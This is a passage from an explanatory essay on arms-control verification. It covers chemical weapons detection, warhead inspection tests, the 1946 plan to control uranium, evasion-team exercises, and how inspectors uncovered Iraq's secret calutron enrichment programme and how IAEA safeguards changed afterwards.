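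It is less clear how far this extends beyond relatives of known agents, because the models are trained on measured spectra and analysts would start from agents they know when choosing which molecules to add. With a library a thousand times larger, there are also a thousand times as many chances of an accidental match. Predicted spectra would need approval too, under a procedure designed for laboratory measurements. The working group warns that an adversary could design a molecule that an AI detection system would classify as harmless.

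### Testing warheads by attribute and by template

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict when a state hands over a sealed container and says there is a warhead inside. Opening it or recording its full radiation spectrum would provide strong evidence about whether the claim is true, but could also reveal how the warhead works. In *Evidence of absence*, Podvig, Snyder and Wan attribute most of the remaining obstacles to verified dismantlement to this need to protect design information. Engineers have therefore developed tests in which the instrument takes a detailed measurement behind an information barrier and shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

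An attribute test checks for properties that the parties have agreed a warhead should have. The instrument might check whether plutonium is present, whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum, and whether there is less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. Weapon designers prefer a low share of plutonium-240 because it gives off stray neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early. Because these checks assume a plutonium weapon, a warhead that used only uranium would fail the first one. A lump of weapons plutonium could pass all three without being a warhead.

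A template test compares the container with a reference warhead of the same type. The instrument records the reference item's radiation pattern and checks whether the next item gives the same pattern within measurement error. Nobody has to decide which properties make something a warhead, but the inspectors need one specimen they trust. If the owner supplies a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy will pass. A new design would fail to match, and the inspector would learn only that it differed from the reference. Zero-knowledge methods, which aim to make the comparison without recording the design, also need a trusted reference.

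The engineers built both tests for dismantlement, not to find new weapons. In dismantlement, the owner declares a warhead and the main worry is that the container holds something less valuable, so it is reasonable to assume a known design. The tests can help show that a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete.

Podvig and colleagues propose checking for the absence of nuclear weapons instead, for example at a base from which a state says it has withdrawn them. An object that is not a warhead has no warhead design to protect, so inspectors can examine it with instruments they could not use on a real one. Under New START, they could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear really was. Any object that gives off clearly more neutrons than the background fails, so the check works regardless of the details of a weapon's design, as long as the weapon contains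 enough of something that emits neutrons. Plutonium emits them strongly but highly enriched uranium only weakly, and a weapon that used neither might not register at all.

### Searching for anything unusual

Chemists can also analyse a sample without a list, by trying to account for every substantial peak. They compare the peaks with general libraries, work out possible structures from the fragments, and use other techniques such as nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how a molecule's atoms are connected. To confirm a structure, they can make a tiny amount of the suspected compound and see whether it gives the same results. When the OPCW investigates alleged chemical attacks, it looks for unscheduled chemicals as well as scheduled ones, and for compounds missing from its own database.

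In an ordinary factory, such a search would raise many false alarms. Suppose a sample contains 200 compounds and analysts wrongly judge one harmless compound in 1,000 to be suspicious. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

and for ten such samples it rises to about 86 per cent. Each alarm would oblige the company to explain a by-product that it may never have identified itself.

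A second instrument that measures a different property can reduce the number of false alarms. The OPCW working group recommends evaluating such combinations because a substance that causes a false reading on one sensor is unlikely to cause one on the other. If each method wrongly flagged one compound in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless compound only once in a million, and the risk across the ten samples would fall to about 0.2 per cent. This helps with measurement errors, but if both instruments correctly flagged a compound as unfamiliar, the inspectors would still not know whether it was a weapon or an unpublished pesticide.

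After an attack, investigators know that something in the samples has probably hurt people, and they often know from the symptoms what kind of poison to look for. Routine inspectors have no such clues, so the open search works best after the weapon has been used, when it can establish what happened but can no longer prevent it.

A full analysis could also expose trade secrets, because it would show inspectors the intermediates and impurities in a company's process, from which a competitor might reconstruct it. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, can restrict what leaves the site. The restricted mode is one such limit, but it hides an unlisted agent along with the trade secrets.

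One compromise would be to record everything, show inspectors only the matches, and keep the full data under a joint seal. If a new agent were discovered years later, the parties could search the old records for it. Environmental chemists already search stored spectra for pollutants that nobody had thought of when they took the samples. But a chemical company would have to trust the seal for as long as its process remained valuable, and the parties still couldn't search for an agent until someone had identified it by other means.

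## The 1946 plan to control uranium and have inspectors do research

Any list of weapons or chemicals becomes incomplete when somebody invents another. Barnard and colleagues, the consultants who in 1946 rejected inspection alone as a safeguard against atomic bombs, proposed two remedies that do not depend on a list. An international Atomic Development Authority would own uranium, which every known way of making a bomb required. It would also do research, including on atomic explosives, so that its staff would learn of new dangers before anyone else.

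### Why uranium

Many people in 1946 feared that atomic science was changing too fast for any system of control. The consultants cited a remark attributed to a high official that people would soon be able to extract atomic energy from materials as common as clay. If that were true, guarding uranium would accomplish little.

The consultants replied that complete control of uranium would be enough in principle. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Only the heaviest nuclei split easily enough for this, and uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain the reaction. A reactor can convert thorium, another heavy metal, into an explosive material, but it needs uranium to start. The consultants also proposed controlling thorium because they expected some uranium to leak out of the system.

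Uranium is a common input, a material or resource that every known route to a weapon needs. Inspectors who control a common input do not have to foresee the route. A state might enrich uranium by a method nobody has heard of, but it would still have to obtain the uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes well-tested facts as "firm anchor points" for a system of control, and gives uranium's unique role as an example. The consultants claimed only that a scheme limited to uranium and thorium would probably stay valid for "the next decade or two". They thought that if another material became usable, adding it to a working system would be easier than setting up the original system.

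### Making the mine itself the offence

The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would operate all the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium in dangerous amounts. Governments and companies could lease material from the authority to work with radioactive tracers and small research reactors, and later with some power reactors.

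A government that opened its own uranium mine would be in breach whatever it planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would not have to prove a motive, as they would under a treaty that bans purposes, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to discover an activity that should not exist than to tell whether someone was misusing a lawful one. In *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the physicist James Acton quoted them to support a similar point about modern inspections. He argued that the IAEA should judge what a state has done, because it has no mandate to assess intentions and could hardly do so if it had one.

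The rule also eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. A small gap in a lawful plant's accounts may be only measurement error, but a secret uranium mine would itself be a violation. Some cases would still be unclear, because miners also bring up uranium when they dig for gold, vanadium or phosphate.

The consultants conceded that a state might hide a single illegal operation, but they expected a whole programme, from ore to bombs, to be impossible to hide. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government for access.

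### Fusion bombs and denatured plutonium

Later weapons tests challenged two of the consultants' technical judgements. They had written, for example, that fusion reactions, which join light nuclei and power the sun, could not be maintained on earth for the foreseeable future. Less than seven years later, on 1 November 1952, the United States destroyed a Pacific island with a thermonuclear device, which gets part of its energy from fusion.

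The 1946 sentence was about maintaining a reaction, but a bomb needs fusion for only a fraction of a second. It may also leave out some of what the consultants knew. Scientists at Los Alamos had studied the idea of a fusion bomb during the war, and the consultants acknowledged that some facts had been left out of their report for security reasons.

Control of uranium would still have covered the 1952 device, which used a fission bomb to ignite the fusion fuel and got much of its energy from fission in a heavy uranium casing. But a fusion bomb produces a much larger explosion from a given amount of uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who knew how much a state held could no longer infer the same limit on the damage it could do.

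The consultants' trust in denaturing turned out worse. Denaturing plutonium or explosive uranium means mixing it with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable as reactor fuel. The consultants thought that power reactors running on denatured material were safe enough to leave to individual nations under light supervision, and that they might supply about half of all atomic power. They estimated that a state that seized the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

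The idea has held up fairly well for uranium. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent of the explosive isotope, uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. The idea has not held up for plutonium. In 1962, in Nevada, the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240 than weapon designers prefer. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the yield was below 20 kilotons, and the test confirmed that such plutonium could serve as a nuclear explosive.

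It is still unclear how far this one test discredits denaturing. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium …?*, notes the irony that a test that seemed to settle the question has caused some of the most controversy. In 1962 American officials called plutonium reactor-grade if it had more than 7 per cent plutonium-240, while the later definition starts at about 19 per cent. The device may therefore have contained less plutonium-240 than the spent fuel of a modern power reactor. The IAEA nevertheless makes no allowance for this kind of denaturing. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb whatever the mixture of isotopes, unless at least 80 per cent is plutonium-238.

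Barnard and colleagues warned that new developments might make denatured material usable in bombs, and gave this as a reason to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work. If the authority had existed in 1962, it would probably have had to take back the power reactors it had licensed to run on denatured plutonium. But the United States kept the 1962 result secret until July 1977, so an inspectorate that relied on governments for its science could have gone on treating the fuel as safe for another 15 years.

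### What makes a good common input

An input is a good target for control if every route to the weapon requires it, it is scarce enough for an agency to find and hold the sources, obtaining or using it is visible, and a violator needs more of it than civil use would explain. The same conditions apply to computing power, the input usually proposed for agreements on AI.

An input is most reliably necessary when physics requires it. The consultants noted that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They thought this would quite probably always be true, but was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later did the same work with a few per cent of the electricity. Inspectors who had relied on heavy power use to find enrichment plants could no longer have found them that way, but a centrifuge plant still needs uranium. Reactors also start from uranium when they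 make neptunium and americium, the two less common bomb materials that the IAEA monitors.

Uranium has turned out to be less scarce than the consultants hoped. They expected rich deposits only under special geological conditions, which would have limited the areas the authority had to survey. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study of how to verify a broad ban on weapons, counted 637 uranium and vanadium mines and mills in the United States alone in 1954. It estimated that covering them would take 1,200 inspectors.

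The condition about quantity is now the hardest for uranium to meet. Only 0.71 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. To make an amount *P* of enriched uranium, a plant must take in an amount *F* of natural uranium:

*F* = *P* × (*x*ₚ − *x*ᵥ) / (*x*ₙ − *x*ᵥ)

*x*ₚ, *x*ₙ and *x*ᵥ are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the natural uranium and the waste. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If the waste contains 0.25 per cent, *F* is about 5.4 tonnes. A large power reactor uses fuel made from about 150 to 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so the uranium for one bomb is about 3 per cent of one reactor's annual use.

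In 1946 there were no power reactors and uranium had few commercial uses, so it would have been hard to give an innocent explanation for having several tonnes of it. The consultants' plan would have preserved this advantage for inspectors as civil use grew, by making the authority the only legal source of uranium.

Controlling mines also does not cover material that states already hold. Melman pointed out that after years of large-scale warhead production, even a small percentage error in the accounts could hide dangerous quantities. The world now has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. An error of 1 per cent would be more than 5 tonnes, or over 600 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. This was less of a problem in 1946, when only the United States had a stock and that stock was small.

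Melman's contributors looked for an equivalent of uranium in the production of long-range missiles and found little. Many rocket fuels came from ordinary industrial chemicals, and well-equipped radio shops sold the parts for electronic guidance. The best candidates included precision gyroscopes. Only a few plants could make their components, which were accurate to millionths of an inch. Melman warned that even these gyroscopes might become ordinary equipment if airliners began to need more precise guidance.

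### Germs and pure fusion

Biological agents fail most of the conditions because they reproduce. With enough food, a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes could become a trillion bacteria, weighing about a gram, in 20 hours. A violator needs only a tiny starting culture and can often get one from nature. The anthrax bacterium, for example, lives in the soil of many countries. Growth medium and fermenters have too many civil uses to serve as the common input instead.

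Guarding the known stocks of smallpox virus may no longer be enough to control it. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments agreed to confine those stocks to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Possession anywhere else would be a warning in itself, as a private uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. But in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Their work suggested that a skilled laboratory might no longer need a sample of smallpox to make the virus.

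Controls on uranium would not cover a pure-fusion bomb, which would ignite fusion fuel without a fission bomb. No state has announced building one. The likely fuels are deuterium, which occurs in all water, and tritium, which is scarce, though a bomb might need only a little.

They are hard to ignite. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. The pellet released about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, and the lasers filled a ten-storey building. Inspectors could look for a machine of that size, but the size depends on today's engineering, just as the size of the plants at Oak Ridge depended on the engineering of their time.

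Melman had a different concern about fusion. Experts in 1958 thought that fusion power stations could also produce plutonium, perhaps in much cheaper plants than those of the time. Inspectors who watched only fission reactors would miss this production, but control of uranium ore would cover it because the plutonium would still be made from uranium.

### Inspectors who do research

Controlling uranium helps against new ways of making a known weapon, but not against a weapon made from another material. Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed that the authority do research. If another material turned out to be usable, the authority "should be the first to know" and would then extend the controls to it. It would also study explosives. Barnard and colleagues thought that banning such study would leave everyone ignorant of what a violator might build, and that leaving it to rival nations would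 be dangerous.

The consultants also expected research to improve everyday inspection. The authority could choose ore deposits and plant designs that made theft easier to detect. Its scientists would learn what was going on in national laboratories by working with colleagues there. Its engineers would know the power industry well enough to track the heavy electricity demand of enrichment plants. The consultants expected engineers who came to give advice to find out more than inspectors who came only to check.

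*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed research as a way to recruit staff. It raised the concern that an agency that only policed would attract the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads, whereas a new and growing field would draw ambitious young people, as airlines did.

In March 1958 Melman asked Columbia's teachers of science, engineering and political science whether they would work for a disarmament inspectorate. More than half replied. Of these, 68 per cent would consider a two-year appointment, but only 16 per cent were prepared to join permanently. Many who would consider an appointment might not accept one, and those who replied were probably keener than those who did not. Still, the answers suggest that an inspectorate could recruit able scientists temporarily, even if it could not retain them permanently.

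An agency that studies weapons may also spread knowledge of how to build them, because its staff would come from many countries and could go home with what they had learned. In its covering letter to the 1946 report, Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to debate the plan could save a well-equipped nation up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The committee's schedule only postponed the risk from the agency's staff, because the authority would need to know how to build a bomb in the last stage, when it took over research on explosives.

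National control did not keep the secrets safe either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design in 1945. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan after working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the joint enrichment company of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. An international authority that ran every enrichment plant would also have employed many people with access like Khan's. But the 1946 plan would have made Pakistan's own enrichment plant a plain violation, while in fact Pakistan had joined no treaty that forbade it.

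The danger is greater with biological weapons, because a thief can grow more bacteria from a stolen vial but would still need uranium to use a stolen bomb design. An inspectorate that created new agents to learn how to recognise them could itself cause an outbreak.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Neither remedy was ever tried in full. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The consultants had deliberately avoided enforcement and the veto, according to the US government history *The Manhattan Project*. Before presenting the plan, Baruch added specific penalties for violations, and he wanted to stop members of the United Nations from using the veto to escape them. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto.

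The two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States offered to eliminate its bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, quotes the opposite proposal, which the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, made five days after Baruch's speech. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and then work out how to check the ban. The American order predated Baruch's speech, since the covering letter of March 1946 already stated that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

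The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. A history by the U.S. Department of Energy says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union was meanwhile hurrying to build its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

The negotiations collapsed before the authority had surveyed any deposits, so their failure is not evidence against the technical argument for controlling uranium. It does show how much governments must concede under this method, because an agency that controls a common input needs rights over land and industry wherever the input occurs. Soviet leaders would have had to let foreign geologists search their country while the United States still had its bombs. States later accepted a weaker system, in which the IAEA, founded in 1957, checks their accounts of the uranium and plutonium they continue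 to own.

### Teams that practise evasion

Melman found a cheaper way to look for what inspectors might miss. He organised three "evasion teams" and asked each to plan how to beat the inspection system his study proposed. The teams had the same instructions but worked separately and had different mixes of occupations. None included soldiers or government officials.

Melman assumed that a violator would want 200 to 400 large missiles, which would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to make. The teams agreed that intricate weapons would be very difficult to produce in secret. Team B thought that hiding weapons before the inspections were fully in place was more promising, and Melman came to agree. Team B also suggested fixed underwater missile launchers and described weapons that as few as six people could operate. Melman had expected the large workforce needed for production to expose a violator,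 but a state that hid finished missiles would need far fewer people.

Several teams are more likely to think of a route than one. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of thinking of a particular route, the chance that at least one of three teams does so is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

and with ten teams it is about 97 per cent. In practice the teams' chances are not independent, because their members have read much the same research and share many assumptions. If the route depends on an unpublished discovery, each team's chance is close to zero and adding more teams hardly helps.

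Melman gave an example of an assumption that inspectors shared. One underground group made small arms inside a tannery, which smelled so bad that the inspecting officers never thought of going in. He recommended drawing inspectors from many countries, because a scene that looks normal to people from one culture may look odd to people from another. Evasion teams would benefit from the same mixture.

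A good evasion plan is also useful to a real violator. Melman admitted that the teams' reports might dismay many readers, but he published them and pointed out that the main technical possibilities were already public. *The New York Times*, for example, had reported in April 1958 that the US Navy had successfully fired missiles from underwater.

### Advisory boards

Melman wanted the inspectorate to do some of its own research on better measuring instruments and new ways of detecting violations, which carries less risk than research on explosives. He also saw a strong case for letting the international authority redefine what counted as illicit, because a government might otherwise restrict inspectors to an obsolete technology. Today's inspectorates do some work on instruments and methods, often with help from national laboratories. Governments have kept the power to change the rules, which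 is one reason it took so long to add the Novichok agents to the chemical schedules.

The chemical inspectorate relies largely on its Scientific Advisory Board for warning of new weapons. The board's 25 experts review developments in science and report to the Director-General. They can notice a trend that other scientists have written about, such as the use of AI to propose toxic molecules. The board is much less useful when the important facts are secret, as they were with the Novichok agents.

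A research agency like the one proposed in 1946 could have made each suspected Novichok compound in tiny amounts and measured its properties. Inspectors might have had reliable reference data years before the Salisbury attack, but the agency's international staff would also have learned which recipes worked.

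## Iraq's unexpected enrichment method and the search for undeclared activity

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so accepted IAEA checks on its accounts of nuclear material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that it had spent most of a decade on a secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme relied mainly on calutrons, machines that outside experts had considered obsolete.

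### Why Iraq chose calutrons

Uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, is slightly lighter than the common uranium-238. Most experts expected Iraq to separate the two with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but it had put more effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses machines called calutrons. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through the field of a large magnet, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The mass spectrometers that chemical inspectors use can sort fragments in the same way, but a calutron has to collect far more material.

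The United States built calutrons during the Second World War to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and gave them up once it had a working gaseous-diffusion plant. Because the machines were slow and inefficient, American analysts had discounted the possibility that Iraq was using them, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

Iraq's scientists compared enrichment methods in 1981, the year Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that they considered centrifuges too difficult at that stage. Calutrons had no fast-moving parts, and the United States had declassified much of the technology. Iraq also had large hydroelectric plants that were often idle, so the cost of electricity mattered less to it than to most countries.

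The method also let Iraq buy what it needed without attracting attention. Davis and Kay (1992), two of the inspectors, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics were all uncontrolled items that any research laboratory could order. Iraq had the magnets' iron pole pieces, which were 4.5 metres across, cast abroad in a rough form that did not reveal their purpose, and finished them at home.

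Putting the calutron parts on a control list might not have stopped Iraq. The special steel and carbon-fibre rotors for its centrifuges were controlled, but it still obtained plenty of them from Western suppliers. Davis and Kay leave open whether the sheer number of ordinary parts Iraq bought for the calutrons should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

Davis and Kay cite an estimate that the whole weapons programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Its first large calutron plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Eight of the plant's planned 70 main separators were running when the bombing began. Davis and Kay calculate that the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at design levels, enough for one or two bombs.

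Albright, who also took part in the inspections, later reviewed the Iraqi progress reports and reached lower figures. He puts the plant's design output at about 13 kilograms a year. In November 1990, their best month, the eight separators made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. The design called for the equivalent of 2,900 grams, so they achieved about 5 per cent of the planned output. Although the experts were wrong to assume that nobody would try calutrons, they had good reason to think the method was slow.

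### Why regular inspections missed it

Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. These occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Iraq was running experimental separators elsewhere on the site from 1987.

*Knowledge Acquisition Skills Training for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Inspections* (Morris and Toquam, 1993) explains that the safeguards system was based on the assumption that a state wanting a bomb would take the material from its declared plants. Inspectors therefore worked as auditors, comparing records with measurements and checking seals and cameras. Even at the declared reactors, they missed Iraq's secret production of a few grams of plutonium.

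IAEA (2013) maintains that the agency's standard agreements gave it the right and the obligation to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could also call for a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record of any government asking for such an inspection in Iraq or supplying data that would have justified one. The agency's directors also had a policy against working with intelligence services, so they would probably have turned down their tips.

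Before the war, inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment programme mostly because none of them was in a position to see the traces the separators left. It therefore hardly mattered whether they would have recognised a calutron.

### How inspectors found the programme

Iraq's reaction to an air raid first drew attention to Tarmiya. During the war, American planners thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Large raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, a site with identical buildings.

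In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and open it to inspection. The first team arrived on 14 May, and one of its early aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. It found wrecked buildings that had been stripped of equipment and, in places, demolished further after the bombing.

At Tarmiya the team could rule out both centrifuges and missiles, but it could not explain the electricity supply. The site's substation could deliver 175 megawatts, far more than Iraq would have needed to make transformers there, as it claimed to have done. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimated in 2005 that a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for ten bombs a year would use about 0.3 megawatts. Iraq had buried the power lines because it knew the load might give the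 plant away.

Three new pieces of information arrived before the second inspection. Overhead images showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. An engineer who had fled the country described a huge electromagnetic separation project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya.

The second team spent late June chasing the discs. On 23 June, guards kept it out of a military camp where the equipment was known to be, and by the time it got in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June, the inspectors went without warning to another camp, near Fallujah, in what Davis and Kay believed was the first no-notice inspection ever. The guards again refused entry but let some of the team climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the camp and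 photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July, Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work.

### Which evidence needed the right idea

Most of this evidence had one part that anyone could have noticed and another that only somebody thinking of calutrons could have interpreted.

| Evidence | What inspectors or analysts could tell without thinking of calutrons | What they needed the idea of calutrons to tell |
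|---|---|---|
| Iraq's rush to empty the bombed building | The building was important | What had been inside |
| Electrical load at Tarmiya | Iraq's account of the site was false | The supply suited rows of large magnets |
| Overhead images of buried discs | Iraq was hiding heavy equipment | The discs were magnet poles |
| Photographs of the buildings | They suited neither centrifuges nor missiles | They suited electromagnetic separation |
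| The defector's account | He named the method himself | Whether his account was technically credible |
| The no-notice inspection | Iraq was breaking the UN resolution | What the trucks were carrying |

The entries in the middle column would have been enough to accuse Iraq of hiding something, even if nobody had worked out what it was. The first team expected centrifuges, but it still recorded a power supply that made no sense for centrifuges. It also took photographs, which people with different knowledge could re-examine later. Even so, Davis and Kay recall that some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had committed so much to calutrons.

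Inspectors could not expect the same evidence in peacetime. Several of the clues came from Iraq's hurried attempts to hide equipment from bombers and inspectors, and the rest depended on access to Tarmiya, which the agency had only because Iraq had lost a war. The electrical load was suspicious because inspectors could compare it with a declared use, but before the war Tarmiya had no declared nuclear use.

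The defector also came late. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons, and expect them to work even better against production, which involves more people. Suppose an average of 10,000 people worked on Iraq's programme for ten years, and each had a chance of one in 50,000 per year of telling a foreign government about it. The chance of at least one report would be

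1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 86 per cent

Iraq's calutrons apparently stayed secret until after the 1991 Gulf War. People living in a police state may have been less likely to talk, or may not have understood what they were building. Someone may also have told an official who did not believe it.

### Sampling for particles

After 1991, the IAEA set out to look for undeclared activity as well as audit what states declared. Its plan, Programme 93+2, included environmental sampling, better analysis of information about each country, and more training for inspectors. The question for each reform is whether it would also help inspectors detect a production route that nobody had thought of.

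Environmental sampling mostly means wiping surfaces for dust. A laboratory can pick tiny particles out of the dust and measure their mix of isotopes. The material from Tarmiya contained about 4 per cent uranium-235, far more than natural uranium does. A particle with that composition shows somebody has enriched uranium, whether with a calutron, a centrifuge or a machine inspectors have never heard of.

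Sampling therefore requires inspectors to guess the material but not the method, and it is the reform best suited to detecting an unknown enrichment process. The National Academies think it highly likely that samples taken at a suspect site would reveal significant enrichment. They are less optimistic about finding an unknown site from far away. Krypton-85, a gas that spent fuel releases when a plant extracts plutonium from it, may be detectable more than 100 kilometres downwind. Enrichment plants usually release much less, and the uranium compounds that escape soon turn into naturally occurring ones, so only particles with an unnatural mix of isotopes would reveal a plant.

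A particle also does not show where the enrichment took place. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment in 2003, much of it turned out to have come from Pakistan on imported parts. Inspectors also have to choose where to sample. In 2019, after Israel had publicly identified a warehouse site at Turquzabad, near Tehran, they found processed uranium there. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed Turquzabad and two other locations as part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

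### The Additional Protocol

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension of a state's safeguards agreement. States that accept it must declare their uranium mines, the buildings on each nuclear site and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, apart from basic research. Inspectors can ask to go anywhere on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there for another inspection.

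Under these rules, inspectors could have entered the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha without suspecting calutrons, because the right of access covers every building. Tarmiya would have been harder because it was not a declared nuclear site, so the agency would first have had to pick it out from all the other industrial sites in Iraq. The protocol allows inspectors to request environmental samples at places the agency names, but that does not help the agency choose them.

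Other parts of the protocol depend on foresight. Its annexes list the manufacturing that states must declare and the equipment whose export they must report. The lists now include electromagnetic separators, which Iraq used, but they would not cover a new kind of machine unless governments amended them. VCDNP's *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), from a Vienna research centre, devotes a section to updating the two annexes.

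The declarations about uranium may be more useful against an unknown method, because every method needs uranium. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and extracted some from phosphate ore. Efficient enrichment would have used about 5.4 tonnes per bomb, so Iraq had enough for some 70 bombs. An agency that had known about the uranium could have asked what it was for, even without knowing how Iraq planned to enrich it.

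Accounts of this kind are never exact. South Africa gave up its six bombs and then opened its records to the IAEA in 1993. Inspectors recalculated the daily output of its enrichment plant over the plant's whole life. The programme was small and South Africa was cooperating, but their total was still uncertain by just under 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, almost exactly the amount the agency counts as enough for a bomb.

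As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, but only 144 had the protocol in force (IAEA 2025). The agency must finish a wider evaluation before it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material, including any undeclared material, is in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the protocol in force (European Union 2026). For states without the protocol, its conclusions cover only declared material.

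### The physical model and acquisition paths

Inspectors with wider access still need to know what to look for. The agency's physical model is a reference work that describes how a state could get from uranium ore to weapon material. *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (Feldman and Reed, 2017) explains that the model has a separate volume for each major step and connects activities with their indicators. For electromagnetic separation, the indicators might include large magnets, vacuum pumps and a heavy demand for electricity. An analyst who finds a purchase of such magnets can look up their possible uses.

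The model reduces the risk of forgetting a known method, as happened with calutrons, but it cannot list indicators for a method its writers do not know. Experts from member states update it periodically, and in 1991 such experts were among those who had overlooked calutrons. A method in the model may also still get little attention. In 2005 the National Academies again called it highly unlikely that a state would secretly use electromagnetic separation, unless it could not obtain centrifuge technology. Iraq had started with calutrons because it considered centrifuges too difficult.

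A gap in the model would not leave inspectors with nothing, however, because an unknown enrichment method would probably still be surrounded by familiar steps. A state would have to mine or import uranium, convert it into a suitable compound, and later turn the enriched product into metal. Suppose a programme has five steps and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting each. If the model covers all five, the chance of detecting at least one is

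1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

If one step is missing from the model and inspectors have no chance of detecting it, the figure falls only to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. This assumes that the chances are independent. A state that can hide one step may well be able to hide the others too, which would lower the true figures. The figure would also fall further if a new method made several familiar steps unnecessary.

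The agency's analysts also use the model to map a state's acquisition paths. They count a path as technically plausible if the state could obtain enough material for one bomb within five years. Iraq's calutrons might have failed this test at first. Research began in 1982, and Albright thinks Iraq could not have produced its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium before 1992, and probably would have needed longer. Analysts who knew everything about the project in 1982 could therefore still have left it out. They would have needed to add it as the work advanced, which they could have done only if someone had told them about the progress.

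After the Iraq inspections, Thorne advised against ruling out any possibility. This is hard to turn into an inspection plan, because an agency with a limited budget has to rank the possibilities and will put a method that looks wasteful near the bottom. Iraq chose calutrons even though they were costly and labour-intensive. Analysts would therefore do better to ask what a particular government could build and buy than what an efficient engineer would choose.

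### South Korea's lasers

South Korean scientists used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, a small part of it to 77 per cent uranium-235. Laser enrichment uses light of a carefully chosen colour to excite one isotope so that it can be separated from the other. The government reported the experiments to the IAEA in August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol had come into force.

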